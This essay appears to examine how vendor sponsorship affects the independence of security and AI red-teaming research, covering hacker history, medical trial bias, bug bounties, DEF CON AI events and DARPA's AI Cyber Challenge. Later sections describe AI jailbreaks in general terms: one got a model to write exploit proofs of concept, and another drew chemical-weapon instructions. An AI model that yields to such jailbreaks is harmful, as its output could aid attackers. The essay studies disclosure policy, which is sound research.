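In the 1990s hackers had less to lose by offending software companies. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how hackers used the Bugtraq mailing list to publish flaws in detail, partly to shame vendors into fixing them. Microsoft was their favourite target. A Boston group called the L0pht released a tool that exposed how weakly Windows protected passwords, and another group released one that could control a Windows computer remotely.

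In July 1997 Microsoft employees met three of their loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One critic called the dinner a "good first effort". Another, Peiter Zatko of the hacker group the L0pht, said he had wanted to walk out after about seven minutes. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring hackers. A L0pht member described the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". The L0pht had merged in 2000 with @stake, a new security company that advertised how many hackers it employed.

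As jobs appeared, some hackers stopped using pseudonyms because they wanted credit for their work. This probably made criticism riskier, because a vendor can more easily refuse to hire a critic whose real name it knows.

Goerzen and Coleman conclude in *Hacking Security* that many hackers who entered the industry "lost their oppositional edge". Their history, based on dozens of interviews and a large archive, is good evidence of how hackers joined the industry. It is weaker evidence that employment made them quieter, because the study did not measure how often the same people criticised vendors before and after joining. Some hackers may have had less to criticise once Microsoft began doing what they had asked.

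Hackers in the "anti-security" movement, which began around 1999, had long resented "corporate sellouts who claim to be hackers", according to a writer in the hacker magazine Phrack. In 2002 a speaker known as Gweeds called corporate-sponsored security conferences a scam and singled out Black Hat, according to an article reposted on the mailing list Information Security News. Other people disputed his claims. Some hackers also attacked security professionals' computers. *White-Hat Hate Crimes on the Rise* (McWilliams, 2002) reported that intruders had put the security analyst Ryan Russell's private e-mails on the internet.

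The movement is a poor guide to whether money silences criticism, because its members thought security professionals were disclosing too much. They wanted to keep flaws secret among underground hackers, and they accused the security industry of publishing flaws to frighten customers into buying its products.

### Dan Geer and @stake

By 2003 @stake had worked for Microsoft for several years. On 24 September, @stake's chief technology officer, Dan Geer, and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security problem, because a virus that could infect one Windows computer could infect most of the world's computers. The next day, @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there.

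@stake said it had not approved Geer's part in the report and did not share his views. @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had asked for his dismissal. Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director and a former member of the L0pht, agreed that using a variety of software improves security but thought the report was one-sided. He also said Geer had presented his own opinions as the company's, according to *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism* (Bridis, 2003). Geer had told reporters that the opinions were his alone.

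*More on Dan Geer* (Stormwalker, 2003) quotes a Computerworld article in which an unnamed @stake official was more direct. The official said the firing was about "ethics and respect for clients", and that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client. If that is right, Microsoft did not need to ask @stake to fire him.

Accounts of when @stake learned of the report do not fit together well. *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003) reports that @stake officials said they had not known about the report until its publication on Wednesday. But according to *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing* (Fitzgerald, 2003), a Microsoft spokesman said @stake had contacted Microsoft late on Tuesday night to express its disappointment with the report. An @stake spokeswoman said she knew nothing about that contact.

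@stake also gave Tuesday as Geer's last day. Its chief executive, James Mobley, later said he had tried to phone Geer several times but reached him only after the report came out, and dismissed him then (Verton (2003), in *Sidebar*). None of this shows that Microsoft demanded the firing, but if Microsoft's spokesman was right, @stake was already reassuring its client before the report was public.

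There is a reasonable defence of @stake. Microsoft had let @stake examine its software's design, and a client might stop doing that if a consultant's senior executive publicly attacked it. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply, Robichaux (2003) argued that @stake was simply controlling who could speak for it. The report's publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, also counted Microsoft's rivals among its members. The Associated Press said the association had funded the report too, which the authors denied.

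Geer replied that he had said similar things for years and that @stake had often congratulated him on them. In *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003), he said it would be "forever impossible to ascertain" whether Microsoft had played a part, and that powerful companies seldom need to ask. His co-author Bruce Schneier made much the same point. Schneier criticised the firing although he sat on @stake's advisory board, so ties to a company do not silence everyone.

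More worryingly, Geer said that nine academics he asked to co-author the report all refused because it was "too hot for their position". They had tenure, he said, but still needed funding. They refused before @stake dismissed him, so they were not reacting to his dismissal. However, this is Geer's account of their motives, and at least one researcher he approached gave a different reason. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University had read drafts while serving as an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft, and decided it was not the right time to add his name.

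Geer's career survived. He said he received many offers, and he later became chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that works for US intelligence agencies. He thought his reputation had been worth more to @stake than @stake's was to him. A junior consultant could not say the same, and might learn from his case not to criticize clients. She could resign first, as Michael Lynn did before his Cisco talk in 2005, but she would lose her salary.

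### Facebook's call to Synack

A vendor can also influence a researcher through the researcher's employer, even if that employer does not work for the vendor. In 2015 Wesley Wineberg was a contractor for Synack, which pays outside researchers to test its clients' systems. In his own time, he looked for flaws in Instagram under the bug bounty run by its owner, Facebook. In October he reported a way to run his own commands on an Instagram server, and Facebook paid him $2,500.

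Wineberg had also found access keys on the server. He used them to reach stored copies of Instagram's source code and secret keys that he said would let him impersonate Instagram or any of its users. He downloaded some of this material and reported the problem on 1 December. The same day, Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, called Synack's chief executive, Jay Kaplan.

Wineberg and Stamos gave different accounts of the call, and Wineberg had his only second-hand.

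| | Wineberg's account | Stamos's and Facebook's account |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threats | Stamos did not want to involve lawyers but was unsure whether to go to the police | Stamos wanted to keep lawyers out of it and threatened nobody |
| Publication | Wineberg had to keep all his findings private permanently | He could publish the flaw, but not the private information he had taken |
| His job | A less understanding company could have dismissed him | Stamos did not ask for his dismissal, but said his behaviour reflected badly on him and Synack |
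| The download | Facebook's rules did not specifically forbid it | It was unnecessary, unethical and outside the bounty's rules |

Facebook had good grounds to object to the download. A researcher can show that a key works without copying what it unlocks, and the bounty's promise not to sue depended on a good-faith effort to avoid violating privacy. Wineberg replied that he had asked Facebook whether he should go further and had received no answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack*. He compared Facebook's rules with Microsoft's, which told researchers to stop once they had proved a flaw. Stamos agreed to consider making Facebook's policy more explicit.

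Facebook took the matter to Synack. Stamos said he had believed Wineberg was working on Synack's behalf. Synack replied that he was not and that Facebook was not a customer. But Synack might have wanted Facebook's business, so Kaplan had a reason to keep Stamos happy even if Stamos did not intend to use that leverage. Wineberg said he "could have easily lost" his job, according to Naked Security's *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found “Instagram’s Million Dollar Bug”*.

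He did not, and Synack publicly called him well respected. He published his account about two weeks after the call. He later joined a Microsoft team that attacked the company's own systems, then left in 2018 to hack for bounties full time, according to *Bug bounty startup Synack valued at $500 million* (Hackett, 2020). The call did not silence him or end his career. A contractor with a more nervous employer might not have published, and there would then have been no public dispute to study.

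### Job offers, scores and invitations

Earlier in 2015, Facebook withdrew an internship offer from Aran Khanna, a Harvard student who had released a tool that used location data from Facebook's Messenger to map people's movements. Facebook said the tool broke its terms. Fortune's *Threat Sheet* (2015) argued that the company had known for years how much Messenger revealed and had done nothing about it.

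Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, thought Khanna had gone too far. Rice may well have been right, since the tool let strangers follow real people. But he had worked for Facebook, and Fortune described HackerOne as Facebook-backed. In a small industry, it can be hard to find a knowledgeable commentator with no connection to the vendor.

Bounty hunters without an employer still depend on platforms. HackerOne raises a researcher's reputation score when a vendor accepts a report and can lower it when a vendor rejects one. Researchers with good records get more invitations to private programmes and live events. The companies a hunter might criticise therefore help decide how much work she gets, and she may worry about this even if no vendor abuses that power.

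### What publishing might cost

This example uses invented figures to show how these pressures combine. Suppose a researcher has found a serious flaw that the vendor wants kept quiet. Publishing would improve her standing, which she values at $10,000. It would also cost her a $25,000 bounty and future invitations worth $20,000, and carry a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $200,000. The lawsuit risk adds an expected $10,000, so the total expected cost is $55,000.

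| Illustrative figures, in thousands of dollars | No protection | Safe harbor | Safe harbor and a right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in standing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost bounty | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Lost invitations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected legal loss | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of publishing | −45 | −35 | −10 |

A complete safe harbor removes $10,000 of the cost. A contract that lets her publish and keep the bounty removes another $25,000. She still loses $10,000 by publishing, because the invitations are worth twice as much to her as the improved standing.

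The table assumes she is certain to lose the invitations, but in practice she would have to guess. Let S be the gain in standing, B the bounty, I the value of the invitations and p her estimate of the chance of losing them. Let q be the chance of a lawsuit and L its cost. She comes out ahead only if

S > B + pI + qL.

With both protections, B and qL are zero, so she gains by publishing if p is below 10/20, or 50%. An organiser could therefore change her decision by convincing her that critics usually come back. It could also discourage her, without punishing anyone, by letting her suspect that they don't.

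The result also depends on how well known the researcher is. If publishing would improve a famous researcher's reputation by an amount worth $30,000 to him, he would gain $10,000 with both protections, even if he was sure to lose the invitations. Neither calculation includes the benefit to the product's users. Some researchers publish because they care about that benefit, and they may accept a loss, but a system that relies on them will miss flaws found by people who can't afford one.

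### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials that drug and device companies paid for with trials they did not. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, in 2017 Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 of these comparisons, which covered more than 8,000 trials. The review found that industry-funded trials were 27% more likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials would.

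The evidence on harms is less clear. An earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The 2017 estimate was too uncertain to show a difference either way.

In the Cochrane review, industry-funded trials did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so checking how carefully a company ran its trial would not reveal the bias. The bias may come from choices such as which drug to compare with the new one, or which results to publish. These resemble the choice of target and rules at a hacking contest.

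Companies pay for large trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, so some of the difference may not be bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Even the lower figure is high, as one would expect if companies had chosen promising drugs.

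The effect seems strongest where researchers have to make many assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, were worth their price. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's own statin was good value. Such studies rely on estimates of future costs and benefits, and small changes in those estimates can alter the conclusion.

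Sponsored studies sometimes report worse results for a product than independent ones do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in laboratory studies done before human trials, statins appeared more than twice as effective when industry had not paid. Only 15 of the 49 studies analysed had any declared industry funding, so the comparison is not very secure. A sensible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials wants to know early if the drug will fail. A vendor testing a product privately before release has the same reason to want bad news, but its interests change when the results are about to become public.

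### How far the medical evidence applies to hacking

The 27% figure does not apply to security. Honest doctors can disagree about whether a drug works, but a contestant at Pwn2Own either takes over the computer or doesn't. A sponsor's money could still affect which product a researcher attacks, how long she tries, whether she publishes, and how serious she says the flaw is.

The last of these has a close parallel in medicine, where Cochrane found that the conclusions of industry-funded papers matched their own results less often than those of other papers. A security researcher could likewise describe an attack accurately and then call it "unlikely in practice" because she wants to work for the vendor.

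Tests of AI models are more like drug trials, because a model's failure rate depends on the questions, the number of attempts and who judges whether an answer is harmful. Even the independent judges at DEF CON in 2023 disagreed about whether one answer was harmful. Sponsorship could therefore probably affect a report on a chatbot's safety more than a demonstration that someone can break into a browser.

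Any such effect is also harder to measure in security than in medicine. Medical journals usually require authors to declare their funding, and many trials appear in a public register before they begin. Security researchers don't normally register their attempts to break a product, so outsiders can't count failed attempts or unpublished findings.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the computer science academics whose funding the two authors could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the ties are common, but the authors did not measure whether the money changed anyone's findings. It would be fairly easy to test this directly by giving experienced researchers the same description of a flaw, changing only the vendor's name, and seeing whether they rated the flaw as less serious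 when the vendor was one that paid them.

### One reader for the Fable report

The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 in response to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive had discussed the problem with the White House by phone. Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive who had criticised secrecy in bug bounties, and asked for her opinion.

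Moussouris published *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* on the website of Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers had given the models code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After Fable complied with the request to fix the code, they took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris said this should never have led to an export control.

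She thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Other people could check some of her claims, but not the most important one.

| Moussouris's claim | Who could check it in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The report describes only ordinary defensive requests | People with a copy of the report |
| Other models have almost all the same abilities | Anyone with access to those models |
| Anthropic was not paying her | Moussouris and Anthropic |
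| A fix would make Fable worse for defenders | Nobody, until Anthropic released one |

People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave Axios a different account for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They said the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that an attacker can exploit a flaw. They and Moussouris may have been describing the same scripts, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack again. Whether the finding was minor depends partly on how well the scripts worked and how much the researchers had to add by hand, which an outsider would need the report to judge.

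Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter opposing the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report, so the letter was not a second opinion on it. The letter did name models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI as able to do similar work, a claim other researchers could test. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, but his evidence was second-hand.

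Moussouris told The Atlantic that she was unpaid (quoted in Willison, 2026), and there is no reason to doubt her, but payment was probably not the main concern. She had spent years arguing that badly written export controls hurt defenders, and a vendor can get a favourable review from an honest expert by picking one whose views it already knows. She also took some risk, since she sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

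The choice had a downside for Anthropic too. According to Kahn, an official quoted by Axios said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have made the dispute worse. Her politics don't affect whether a script works, but the government had less reason to trust a reviewer it hadn't helped choose, and no other outside expert could confirm what she had read.

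In July, after the government lifted the restrictions, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Anthropic's new safeguards sent routine programming work to a weaker model. This is good evidence that she was willing to annoy the company that had given her privileged access. It is weaker evidence about the June review, because both times she argued for fewer restrictions on the model. She does not say in either post whether Anthropic could have stopped her from publishing if she had found the jailbreak alarming.

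The new safeguards made it possible to check part of her judgement. She had written in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic said its new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so she may have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, unless attackers can get around the filter by changing their wording. She was right that a fix would make the model less useful, since Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

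## Which rules keep a sponsored event independent?

A sponsored event needs a rule for each of the six decisions, because a vendor that gives up control of one can often get the same result through another. Halden, the lock maker in the invented example, gave up control of five and still got the papers it wanted. Each rule has a drawback, and a determined sponsor can evade most of them.

### Target and entry

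The safest approach is to choose a target that organizers can get without the vendor's help, by downloading open software or buying the product like any other customer. The Voting Village did this with second-hand voting machines. But buying equipment costs money, and researchers may end up attacking old versions.

If the target is a chatbot that runs only on the vendor's computers, the organiser could ask permission to repeat a sample of the contest's attacks from an ordinary customer account. If attacks that failed in the contest work there, the vendor has probably supplied a better-protected version than the one it sells.

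A sponsor can also steer researchers with prize money, even if the organiser picks the targets. If the sponsor funds a large prize for hacking its strongest product, researchers may spend months on that product and ignore its weaker ones. An organiser could prevent this by pooling the sponsors' money and setting every prize itself, but it would probably raise less money, since a large prize advertises the sponsor's product.

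Open entry means anyone who meets published conditions can take part, with a lottery or a scored qualifying round if too many people apply. It attracts many weak entries, and an organiser whose tests involve biological weapons has to check who people are. A sponsor could use those checks to get around the open-entry rule. For example, a neutral-sounding ban on entrants with open customer complaints would let a vendor exclude a critic by complaining about her. An outside body could do the vetting instead, and the organiser could publish how many people were turned away and why.

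### Scope and judging

The organiser should decide which attacks count, but should consult the vendor first, because the vendor may know that a test could damage customers' data. The organiser should also publish the vendor's requests, so that outsiders can see whether the vendor asked to exclude something dangerous or something embarrassing.

A vendor can still narrow the scope through other documents. Its terms of service may forbid an attack that the contest allows, or the vendor may promise less in a model card, as the maker of OLMo did after the 2024 DEF CON event. The contest agreement should therefore override the terms of service for anything in scope, and the organiser should finalise the list of the vendor's promises before testing starts.

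Judges should have no job, contract or investment with the vendor. Such judges are hard to find because few independent experts can offer enough time. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the judges worked nonstop all weekend to read every submission, according to CSET (2024).

Letting the vendor rule first and having outsiders hear appeals would be cheaper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose this for AI bounties in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A company would publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an expert in the field to apply them. If it overruled the independent expert who heard an appeal, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in public statistics. A company could still weaken the system by choosing sympathetic experts or showing them only part of the evidence, so someone else should choose the experts,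 who should see everything the researcher submitted.

### A publication date the vendor can't veto

A researcher should be free to publish a fixed number of days after she reports a flaw. If the countdown starts only when the vendor closes the report, as on HackerOne, the vendor can delay publication by doing nothing. But with a fixed deadline, attackers will sometimes learn of a flaw before the vendor has repaired it.

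For dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let the researcher describe her work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. She could also warn governments and other affected companies. A vendor could evade this rule by claiming that even a general description is dangerous, so an outsider should settle such disputes.

Anthropic already has a programme that comes close. After the US government restricted Fable 5, the company invited anyone to report jailbreaks that make the model help with cyberattacks. Researchers sign no NDA, can tell other vendors, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, and the coordination rule could let Anthropic block publication if the two sides can't agree on a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why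 this programme is more open than Anthropic's biology bounty. They may be right, but biological jailbreaks are also more dangerous to publish.

### What medical journals and registries have learned

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with sponsors who want a veto over publication. In the late 1980s, Boots Pharmaceuticals paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper versions. She found that the cheaper versions worked just as well. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper shortly before the medical journal JAMA was due to print it. JAMA published it in 1997, after a newspaper exposed the dispute.

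The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose rules many journals follow, tells authors to avoid contracts that let a sponsor interfere with their analysis or publication. ICMJE (2026) revised that guidance in January and added a section on authors' access to data, which they need to make use of a right to publish. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, contracts for industry-funded studies must now explicitly preserve that access.

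Since 2005 the committee's journals have also refused to consider a trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. A registry is a public list where researchers record what they plan to measure, so outsiders can see whether a trial went unpublished or whether the researchers changed the measurements after seeing the results. US law also requires many trials to report results on a government registry within a year of completion.

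Researchers and journals often break these rules:

| Rule | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Sponsors should not control publication | Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined plans for industry-sponsored trials approved in 2000–2003. Of 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to review or reject papers |
| Papers should report the measurements that their authors promised | Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found 58 that needed correcting. The journals published only 23 of the team's 58 letters |
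| US trials should report results within a year | DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials reported on time and 64% reported at all |

The first of these findings is old, and a right to review a paper is much weaker than a right to reject it. The third is the most useful for judging enforcement. US regulators could fine sponsors that missed the deadline more than $10,000 a day, but had fined no one by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because companies have staff to do the paperwork. So a rule that nobody enforces may fail even when the sponsor has no reason to hide anything.

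It is also hard to tell which journals promise to follow the rules. In May 2025 ICMJE stopped listing the journals that claimed to do so.

Hacking events could still copy the registry. Before an event, the organiser would record each target, the planned tests and what would count as success. It would keep the record sealed so that the vendor could not prepare, then publish everything afterwards. If the record listed 40 planned tests and the final report described five, readers would know to ask about the other 35. Somebody would have to check the records, and an organiser that depends on the vendor may not want to.

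### Keeping access after criticism

A vendor could promise everyone who follows the safety rules access for a fixed period, such as three years, and let an outside reviewer decide whether it may end anyone's access early. Alternatively, the organiser could hold the accounts and lend them to researchers. Both arrangements make it harder to stop someone who is misusing the product, so either would need an exception for emergencies.

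The vendor could get round the promise by closing the whole programme or tightening the conditions for everyone. It could also refuse to hire critics, which no event's rules can prevent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) reports that researchers without connections at the leading AI companies feared losing job prospects as well as accounts.

An organiser can at least publish how many critics come back. Suppose that 75% of ordinary participants return the following year, but only eight of 20 critics do. If each critic also had a 75% chance of returning, there would be about a 0.1% chance that eight or fewer came back, so the organiser would need to explain the difference. The critics might have chosen not to return, and the organiser could check this by recording whom it invited.

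This test doesn't work for small events. If there were only two critics, both would stay away about 6% of the time by chance.

### The 2025 plan for reporting AI flaws

These rules protect people at an event, but many researchers find flaws in AI systems on their own. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a three-part system for these researchers, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes. Researchers would use a standard report and follow rules of good conduct. Companies would offer broader bounties and safe harbors. A shared body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass reports to everyone affected and track what developers did about them.

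*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a body could pass reports on. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the ones that concerned them. Meta might subscribe to the tag for one of its Llama models, and a government agency to the tag for effects on cybersecurity. A company would find it harder to bury a report because other organisations would have copies.

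*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free online form for reporting any flaw in an AI system. The form has six required fields and asks for more detail where relevant. Researchers can download their reports and send them themselves, or choose companies, government bodies and databases to receive them. The site does not store reports centrally, so attackers have less to steal.

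*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI in July, when it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI also lacks the most important protection for independence, a date on which the researcher may publish. Of the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared, nine allowed public disclosure, but the comparison does not mark FLARE-AI as allowing it.

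FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems do. A vendor can't easily punish a researcher it can't identify, although its own records may show which account she used. She may also have to give up any reward.

Companies take part voluntarily, so a better reporting form won't make them respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A coordination centre could have told other affected companies and recorded that SpaceXAI had not answered, but it could not have forced the company to fix the problem.

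### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, took AI companies' support without letting them run the contest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. It planned $29.5 million in prizes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalist teams, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

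DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) barred companies that had signed agreements to support the contest from competing or sponsoring a team. The organisers chose the software and did not reveal it in advance. Members of any panel of government judges had to certify that they had no conflicts of interest or disclose the ones they had. Disclosure alone is weak protection because it does not remove the conflict.

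The final depended much less on judges' opinions, because DARPA published the scoring formula beforehand. It multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r was the proportion of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, these penalties dropped the team Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million. A sponsor would have found it hard to influence that result quietly, because anyone with the contest data could repeat the calculation.

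The most unusual rule required finalists to release their systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final, and let DARPA release a system itself if a team refused. By March 2026, the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and their tools were competing with more expensive products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had donated to the competition that helped produce these tools, but neither could withdraw them.

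But the donors gained too. The open-source rule exempted commercial products, so the companies' models stayed closed, and many of the released systems relied on those models. Anthropic and OpenAI received about 94% of the teams' spending on models in the final. Google had donated as much as either of them but received only a small share, so teams were evidently not obliged to use its models in return.

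DARPA's AIxCC contest was easy for AI companies to support because nobody was attacking their models. If a system performed badly, people could blame the team that built it. The *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also required teams to obey the donors' terms of service. This rule mattered little when teams were testing other people's software, but it could have prevented many of the tests if they had been testing Claude or ChatGPT.

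DARPA had interests of its own. It asked federal agencies, non-governmental organisations and utility owners which software worried them, according to Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025). DARPA could change the rules or disqualify a team for violating the "spirit" of the contest, and teams could not share data from a round until it announced the final results. These powers help an organiser deal with cheating but could also protect a government from embarrassment.

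Governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. Kudu Dynamics, a defence contractor whose work includes offensive hacking, coordinated the reporting of real flaws that the systems found. There is no evidence that anyone held a flaw back. DARPA announced 18 real flaws, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, perhaps because they had more time to analyse the results. Their group included competitors and Kudu employees, so their count was not an outside audit. An independent team could check it with all the data, but the release of some data depended on DARPA's timetable.

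### How the events compare

In this table, "vendor" means the company under test mainly makes the decision, "shared" means it has a substantial say, and "independent" means somebody else decides. The table omits the AI Cyber Challenge because its donors' products were not the target. Adding up the ratings would be misleading, since Halden would have scored five out of six.

| Event | Target | Participants | Rules | Judging | Publication | Consequences |
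|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Voting Village | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| Typical private bounty | Vendor | Shared | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Shared |
| 2023 DEF CON AI event | Vendor | Independent | Shared | Independent | Shared | Shared |
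| 2024 DEF CON AI event | Shared | Independent | Shared | Vendor | Independent | Independent |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |

Pwn2Own's rating for target selection is debatable because sponsors can raise the prize for their own products, although the Zero Day Initiative chooses the targets. Judging is independent, even though vendors have some influence over payment. The rules would have been rated "shared" in 2013, when Google helped write them. "Independent" publication means only that the vendor has no veto, and it does not cover researchers who withdraw and sign an NDA.

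The ratings for the Voting Village apply to its second-hand machines. When a vendor brought its own mobile voting system in 2024, it shared the choice of target with the village. The village had no formal panel of judges, but its organisers wrote the public reports without needing the makers' approval.

In a private bounty, the vendor shares decisions about whom to invite and whom to ban with the platform, which chooses many of the participants. Even if the platform's staff read a report first, the vendor is the judge because the vendor decides what to pay.

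At the 2023 DEF CON AI event, the choice of target counts as vendor-controlled because each company chose the model it supplied. Publication could reasonably count as vendor-controlled too, because the organisers had agreed to hide the companies' names, although the organisers still published their findings. Control over consequences was shared, since the organisers decided whom to welcome back and the vendors could refuse to supply another event.

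At the 2024 DEF CON AI event, OLMo's maker shared control over the target and rules because it cooperated in the event and its panel changed the standard of proof. Although the maker was also the judge, publication was independent because the model was open.
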